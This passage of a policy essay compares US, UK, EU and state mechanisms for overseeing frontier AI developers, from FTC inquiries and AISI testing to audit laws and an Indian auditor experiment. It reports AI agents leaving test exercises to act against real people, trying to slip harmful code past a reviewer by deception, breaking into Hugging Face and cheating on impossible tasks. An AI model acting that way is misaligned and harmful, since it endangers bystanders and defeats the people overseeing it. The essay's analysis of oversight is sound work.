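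Facebook is the best-known example. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. The FTC usually has to proceed in these two stages, so the large penalty comes only after a second offence. In Facebook's case that took eight years, a period in which a frontier developer might release dozens of models.

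If a signatory told business customers in February that an independent auditor had tested its controls, when the auditor had only watched a slide presentation, the FTC would have a good case. It would have a much weaker case if the company had said only that it aimed to hold a board meeting, or that its controls were robust, because such claims are hard to prove false. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer vague promises. Microsoft did not sign the Accord, so it has made no promises under it that it could break.

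A deception claim also doesn't suit some victims. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't relying on OpenAI's safety promises when the agents broke in. For harm to bystanders, the FTC could instead call the testing unfair, which requires a substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits of the testing don't outweigh.

State prosecutors are already using the deception theory. On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

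The FTC's own inquiry began in the summer, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the Accord. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae says each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no legal action against either company.

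The inquiry also includes METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The FTC could demand the private version of METR's report, including material that OpenAI kept out of the public version. But outside evaluators may become more reluctant to do such work if it leads to subpoenas.

Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation could be expensive and could force it to change the design of its models. But an FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was not telling the companies to stop and that nothing in its inquiry should get in the way of winning the race for superintelligence, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*.

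Ferguson, who runs the inquiry, has said that there are already plenty of laws for AI, that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that the logs show AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. The last view makes it easier to hold a developer responsible, but it fits poorly with METR's evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. Doubts about his independence are a bigger problem. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Force, whose job is to keep America in the lead, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. A strong case against a signatory could embarrass Trump, who called the Accord "morally binding".

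### Who could stop a model

| | Auditor under the Accord | Government testers under the June order | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The company | The government | The president appoints commissioners, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays? | The company | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and fees from companies that merge |
| What may it see? | Whatever the company agrees to show | The model, if the developer volunteers it | Documents and testimony it can demand by law |
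| What may it publish? | The Accord has no rule, so the contract decides | The government decides, and has kept its testing framework private | Complaints and settlements, but most investigation files stay confidential |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing under the order, though officials can turn to other laws | Unlawful practices, through a settlement or a legal case |

The auditor gets the worst answers, although it will probably be closest to the models. The government could improve several of these answers without choosing the auditors itself, by making the companies publish each auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the main findings, except for details that would help an attacker. The FTC would then have specific claims to check. If only one company published this information, it would risk more lawsuits than its rivals, which is a good reason to require publication from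 all of them.

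## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The US government has legal powers it can use against a developer, but its AI testing centre is small. Britain has gone further on testing and has spent three years hiring people who can test frontier models, but it has given them no legal powers. The European Union has gone further on legal powers, which it wrote into law first, and is still hiring the people. Both cases test the premise, used in the argument from resources, that only the developers and the biggest states have the means to keep advanced AI under control.

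### What Britain built

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, grew out of a task force from earlier that year. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), says it receives £66 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the billion dollars that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought a single training run costs. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's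 governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute wanted these people because they know how developers work, but an outsider might reasonably ask how strict they would be with former colleagues.

Developers have agreed to let the institute test models before release, though no British law requires them to. For some tests, the institute can switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, so it can see what the model is capable of, not only what the public version will do.

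Taxpayers fund the institute's own work, but developers contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund it runs for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million for the fund from OpenAI, along with money from Microsoft. This gives the institute some reason to stay on good terms with a company it tests, although OpenAI isn't paying for tests of its own models.

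### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. The institute was able to check whether that claim was just advertising. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main test, an attack on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

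Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Mythos finished three of its ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On the other hand, Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so an attacker who used more computing might do better. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network.

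That conclusion is careful, and it came from a body that doesn't sell models. The institute had also run the same test on models from several developers, so it could judge how large an advance Mythos was.

A test like this doesn't stay useful for long. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested in May, finished the same network in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second network, which the first version had been unable to finish, in three of ten. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos then substantially exceeded the faster trend too.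 An overseer has to keep building harder tests, including ones with active defenders, or it will soon be unable to tell the best models apart.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026 the institute compared one of its simulated networks with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters and left the agents connected to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, agents went outside the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

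Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and used things it had left on the internet. The runs therefore weren't independent, and these figures don't reliably show how often each model misbehaves.

The institute was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. OpenAI's impossible exercises had pushed its agents towards cheating in much the same way. But the institute's mistake doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agents had what they needed.

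The timing is harder to excuse, because the actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The institute admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour started.

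The institute then shut down every run within about an hour. It told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, before going public, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported the story the following week. OpenAI took much longer to find the attack by its own agents and to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The institute has since tightened internet access, started building live monitoring, and said it would ask METR for an outside review.

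The incident is evidence of competence, but also a warning that giving a government laboratory deeper access to dangerous models creates another place from which they can escape. The institute needs containment as good as the developers', and someone outside the institute should check that too. In this case, the institute chose its own reviewer and was still working out the scope of the review with METR when it published.

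### What the institute can't do

If the institute had concluded that Mythos was too dangerous for anyone to use, it could have told Anthropic and ministers, but it couldn't have stopped the release. A developer can also end the arrangement or offer a less revealing version of a model, and the institute would have no legal remedy.

This dependence could affect the institute's work even if no developer ever threatens it, because the institute, like METR's investigators at OpenAI, needs to be invited back. It has been willing to publish embarrassing findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that the pressure hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't see what it chose to leave out.

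Ministers have more direct influence. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The department that houses the institute therefore also wants to attract AI companies and buy from them, a combination that caused problems in nuclear power.

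The institute still seems to be working on the risk of losing control of AI despite the new emphasis. Its research programme covers whether models behave as intended, whether they can escape human control and how to supervise them if they can't be fully trusted. But Kyle didn't need a vote in Parliament to change the emphasis, and a later minister could narrow the programme just as easily.

### The American centre

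The US government set up a similar body soon after Britain did, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The American body has changed much more since then. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now CAISSI. When it was first renamed, the Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Those are strange duties for a body that tests American companies' products. Like its British counterpart, it can't block a release, but it has far less money and has stopped publishing its research, so the public has less reason to trust its judgment. Its advantage is that its government can act against the developers at home, as the Fable 5 order showed. A better-funded centre could have supplied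 and published the technical case for that order, or shown that there wasn't one.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a series of steps:

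1. The Commission can request documents and information about a model, including how the developer tested it.
2. If the answers aren't good enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. In the worst cases it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
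4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be over €9 billion.

A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a risk. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter, so breaking a promise like those in the White House Accord would carry a penalty.

The EU's access rules are much stronger than anything Britain has. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn from the logs which questions to prepare for next time.

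To limit conflicts of interest, the same rules require the Commission to consider any contracts between an expert and AI developers over at least the previous 12 months before it appoints the expert. The developer may object to an expert but has to give reasons. These precautions are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of experts. For example, the Commission would have to weigh METR's and Apollo Research's agreements with OpenAI before hiring either to examine a model.

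The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the European market, before it has finished investigating. It can do this if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent threat to health, security or another public interest. No British body has a comparable power designed for AI.

The Commission can keep a model from customers in the EU but can't easily stop a company in California from training it or using it internally. The size of the EU market still gives the Commission a good deal of leverage, because few developers would give up European customers to avoid making a model safer. A developer might do so, however, if it thought the Commission's demand was unreasonable or the delay too costly.

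### How the scientific panel can raise an alarm

The Commission appointed 60 experts to its scientific panel in June 2026, for two-year terms. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* notes that members must not work for a developer or have a contract with one during their term, and must declare their interests publicly.

If a member of the panel reads test results suggesting that a widely used model can evade its developer's monitoring, she can ask her colleagues to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a specific risk. Under the European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least half of the members plus one must agree, so she needs 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must explain its reasons, and it gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model without first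 having to show that the developer's documents were inadequate.

The panel can't order the evaluation, and the Commission may decide against one. But the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned alert from a majority of its own experts, especially if the model later caused harm. The larger weakness is that members may not know enough to issue an alert. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but an alert about an unreleased model would probably depend on a leak or a whistleblower. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report breaches.

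### What the Commission has done so far

Companies had a year to comply before enforcement began, and during that time the AI Office mostly held technical discussions with them. The European Commission still calls these discussions its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after getting its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

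Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that these requests covered how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

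In October Virkkunen linked the enforcement work to the summer's accidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because the documents they had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests, so the questions may have come in those same letters. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. They may have done so partly because the law requires them to report serious incidents.

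The Commission may have less power over these cases than it would like. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that an exercise stops being exempt once its agents attack a real company. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test anything outside its own systems. A court might have to settle the question.

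By early December the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine under these powers. Four months is a short time compared with enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act. After that act began to apply to large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened a case against X within months but didn't fine the company until December 2025. Interim measures could avoid such a wait, but nobody yet knows how willing the Commission is to use them.

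### Seventy-one people

Two units of the AI Office do most of this work. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other studies how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models. Together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

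Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the European figure includes compliance staff. The British staff do research and testing, whereas the AI Office also has to write guidelines, answer complaints and process paperwork from dozens of companies. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The planned posts would bring the two units to about 110 people.

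The panel and outside experts can make up some of the difference, but 60 part-time advisers can't replace a permanent team that has built its own tests and run them on successive models. The Commission hasn't yet published anything comparable to the British work on Mythos, so outsiders have little evidence of how well it would evaluate a frontier model.

### What each one lacks

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
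|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The British government | The Commission, which also appoints the panel and any outside experts |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, though OpenAI and Microsoft contribute to a research fund it runs | Taxpayers, through the EU budget |
| What may it see? | Whatever developers agree to show, including unreleased models | Documents and models covered by the Act, down to weights and source code |
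| What may it publish? | Many of its findings, though no law requires it to | Decisions and findings, but it must normally protect trade secrets |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | A model's sale or supply in the EU |

Britain has shown that a medium-sized state can afford to evaluate frontier models even if it can't afford to build them. This counts against the argument that governments lack the resources for the job. But while the money paid for staff and computers, the UK AI Security Institute still relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

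To have legal power as well, the institute would need a right of access in law, and Parliament would have to let somebody delay or block a release. The institute may be the wrong body to do that, because engineers who now talk freely to its testers might send lawyers instead if the testers could halt their product. Parliament could instead give the power to a separate regulator that must respond publicly to the institute's findings. Fixed budgets and directors whom ministers can't easily dismiss would protect both bodies from the next change in ministers' priorities. A British ban would still have less influence on developers than a European one, because they would lose fewer customers by leaving Britain.

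The AI Office has the legal power to act but has not yet shown that it has the competence. Suppose a model due out next month switches off its own monitoring in one test out of five. The Commission could keep it off the European market, but only if the office's staff designed the right test or knew enough to see that the developer's own test was too easy. The office needs more technical staff, salaries that can compete with the developers', and practice. It doesn't have to design every test itself, because the EU and Britain both belong to an international network that is developing common evaluation methods.

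The EU would also have to decide whether its law covers models that a developer uses only internally. Its Commission is no more independent of politics than a British minister. The commissioners who would approve a large fine or a ban want a thriving European AI industry, and they have to consider how the US government would react to a penalty on an American company.

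## Audit laws in California and Illinois, and who pays the auditor

Britain tests frontier models in a government laboratory, and the EU can keep them off its market. California and Illinois leave the checking to private auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. Boeing's representatives worked under a similar arrangement, and so will the auditors under the White House Accord. A field experiment with polluting factories in India measured how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, and tested a remedy.

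### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out whether a developer's safety claims are true, such as a claim that its software monitors every AI agent it runs, and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor can see and how long she has. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how far to rely on an audit.

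- AAL-1 is a time-limited check of a particular system. The auditor might try the monitor on some recorded sessions and find that it works. She would have to trust the developer that the monitor is always on.
- AAL-2 covers the company as a whole. The auditor gets more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells her. She could compare the monitor's logs with records of computer use and spot sessions that nobody monitored.
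- AAL-3 takes fewer assumptions for granted. She might also check whether the records of computer use are complete.
- AAL-4 is continuous and rules out any deception large enough to matter. The developer could not run agents on machines that the auditor didn't know about.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They think the developers of the most advanced models should reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet achievable, presumably in part because an auditor cannot reliably prove that a log is complete when the audited company runs the computers that produce it.

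They also want audits to cover how a company uses its models internally, how it protects them from theft and how its executives make safety decisions. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone would have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Audit results can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a release or a serious accident and automated monitoring of the rest. To protect secrets, a developer could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises.

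The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives outsiders a smaller role. It treats outside assessment as a complement to developers' own testing. This makes sense when a developer needs an expert, such as a virologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help somebody make a weapon. But a developer that calls in outsiders only where it wants help still decides what they examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope of an audit when they find a problem.

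### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditing, which took their final form on 9 September 2026. The first creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with California's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the law's text and earlier versions.

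To register, an auditor gives its name, the laws it audits under, any accreditations, its procedures and a description of itself in up to 500 words. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The register is therefore closer to a directory than to a licence, although the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general.

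The independence rules bar an auditor from examining work that it materially designed or carried out for the same client. This rules out the arrangement Desai warned about, in which a firm builds a developer's controls and then assesses them. The auditor also may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. Nor may it assign anyone to the audit who worked on the audited subject for the developer in the previous 12 months.

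The legislature weakened one of these rules. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to apply to the company soon after the audit has almost as much reason to be lenient as one who is negotiating a salary during it.

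The audit report must include:

- the scope of the audit, its results and the evidence for them;
- measures that would fix each problem, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed its own safety rules, as far as the audit covered them;
- anything the auditor couldn't assess, and any important gaps in its access.

The last item is valuable because the report would include any refusal by the developer to show its logs. But the auditor delivers the report to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

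Licensed accountants count as meeting the requirements on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's own standards. This saves them from complying with two sets of rules. But the state's accountancy board then investigates complaints against them, and its members presumably know more about company accounts than about AI models.

### A credential that nobody has to use

The second law creates a higher grade of auditor. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), by 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free from the control of the companies they assess. IVOs may accept market-rate pay from those companies, but not pay that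 depends on the result.

The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The tobacco treaty's guidelines would not allow an industry such a role, but it is easier to defend here because companies have so much of the expertise. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards, according to *SB 813*, a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, the agency must draw on existing standards instead.

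No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo any audit under this law. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, or to prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could take a careful audit as a sign that the developer was careful. But if the audit identified the fault before the accident, the victim's lawyers could use it against the developer, so a developer that expects an audit to find problems has a reason not to commission one.

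Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers legal protections that the final law omits. In one version, a certificate would have been a defence against liability if the certified model injured someone or damaged property. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. Legal protection would have persuaded more developers to undergo audits, but it would also have made a certificate worth a lot of money, giving developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient organisation that could issue one.

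### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, signed in July 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

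The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that passed the first chamber, requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage from one incident. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including following this framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power.

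The developer writes the framework, so it can pass the audit by promising little. If it promises to test each model once for hacking ability, the auditor can confirm that the developer did so without asking whether the test was too easy. The Accord's audit clause has a similar gap. Still, a framework with a compulsory audit is better than the pledges of 2023, which nobody had the job of checking. The developer also has to publish its reasons within 30 days when it makes an important change to the framework. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but it would have had to explain the change publicly.

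The auditor may see all materials that she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid her to take notes or make copies and may require her to read everything on its premises. The access clause mentions only materials, not interviews with staff or tests of the model.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on her findings. But the developer chooses her and can choose someone else next year. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed. State officials who ask for the report also get it with redactions, so only the auditor and the company are sure to see the full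 findings.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a stricter system for the biggest developers. It first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. Under that draft, the head of the government's AI testing centre would have licensed the auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have a new under secretary in the Commerce Department license them instead.

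The bill has two levels of audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed IVO to assess it continuously, including its internal use of models.

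The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives these verifiers access to staff and systems as well as documents, and sets a timetable:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to judge whether those plans are good enough.
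4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over the wording before officials see it. Officials can see the full text on request and review redactions that seem too broad. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days at first.

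Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it followed them. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can test whether a model helps people attack power stations, but it can't determine by testing how much medical progress would justify a given chance of a blackout. The bill would leave that judgment to a private firm unless the under secretary's regulations gave clear guidance.

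Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this flexibility. He calls the FRONTIER Act Congress's best proposal to date and praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted independent verifiers, likes that they would compete and could lose their licences if their work doesn't hold up. It also calls them accountable for real-world outcomes, which is only partly true. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Without some protection, few firms could get insurance for this work, but with it, the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence, possibly after a disaster.

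Fathom also wants the government to be able to act earlier, and the bill's text supports its complaint. A developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to report, but the bill sets no fine for not carrying out a verifier's recommendations. Regulations could require some corrective action, but otherwise the government would have to wait to act until the danger was imminent.

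The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election.

### Do state laws fragment the standards?

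Levi and colleagues say the Illinois law adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make the same point to argue for a national law with uniform standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer might have to use the same staff and logs to show an auditor in Illinois that it had followed one set of rules and an auditor in another state that it had followed a different set.

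So far there is little sign of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are largely harmonised and in effect set a national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. Only Illinois requires an annual audit, so there is no second audit for it to conflict with. The states have also tried to prevent duplication. Illinois will let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own, and California's SB 813 directs officials to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

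The objection will carry more weight if other states write their own audit laws. The main problem would be a shortage of skilled auditors, not cost. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a co-sponsor as saying that the federal bill covers only a "handful of companies", and those companies can pay for several audits. But if the few teams that can examine a frontier model spend their time on five similar reports, they will have less time to look for serious faults.

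### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat in western India requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains and reports to the state pollution regulator, which can close a plant. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, the same arrangement as in California and Illinois.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new system for two years. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in several ways:

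- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would take place.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

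Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants under the new system responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This is modest relative to how much plants normally differ from one another, but the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

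Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than the auditors' character. The experiment shows less about which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. For example, paying auditors from a central pool might achieve little without back-checks.

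### When an audit deters

A simple invented example shows why honest reports could change how factories or AI developers behave. Suppose a developer gains 100 by skipping a safeguard and pays a penalty of 400 if it is caught. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, it expects to pay 40 and comes out 60 ahead. It breaks even when the expected penalty equals the gain:

400 × chance of detection = 100

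So complying saves the developer money only if the chance that the auditor reports a failure exceeds 25%. If the auditor reports half of all failures, the expected penalty is 200, and the developer loses 100 on average by skipping the safeguard. If the auditor reports only a fifth of failures, the expected penalty is 80, and the developer gains 20 on average. A developer that cares only about money will skip the safeguard in the second case, even though the auditor still produces reports and catches some failures.

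The share of failures an auditor reports depends on both her skill and her honesty. An auditor who finds 80% of failures but reports only a quarter of those reports 20% overall, the same as a perfectly honest auditor who finds only 20%. Rules on independence can solve dishonesty but not lack of skill, which may be the bigger problem in AI.

The Gujarat figures fit the example well. If 59% of plants broke the limit and auditors reported that only 7% did, the auditors caught at most about one offender in eight. Cutting false reports by 80% would raise that share to roughly four in five, if particulates followed the overall pattern. Real polluters face different gains and penalties from those in the example, but the change is large enough to matter under most assumptions.

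The size of the penalty matters just as much. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that Illinois covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping a safeguard let it release a profitable model a week early, it could easily gain more than the $1 million fine for a first violation. That fine alone wouldn't deter it, even if an auditor caught every failure. Bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers could add a good deal to the penalty, which is one reason to publish audit reports. The federal bill's fine of up to $1 million a day is more serious, since a violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million.

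### What may not carry over to AI

The most obvious difference is that pollution in Gujarat could be measured with a meter. An engineer can sample the smoke from a chimney, compare the reading with a legal limit and have a colleague repeat the measurement. If the two readings differ widely, somebody probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest teams that test an AI model for deception can get different results because one gave the model different instructions or more computing time, or because the model detected one of the tests. A regulator that punished auditors for every disagreement would encourage them all to copy the same method to avoid punishment.

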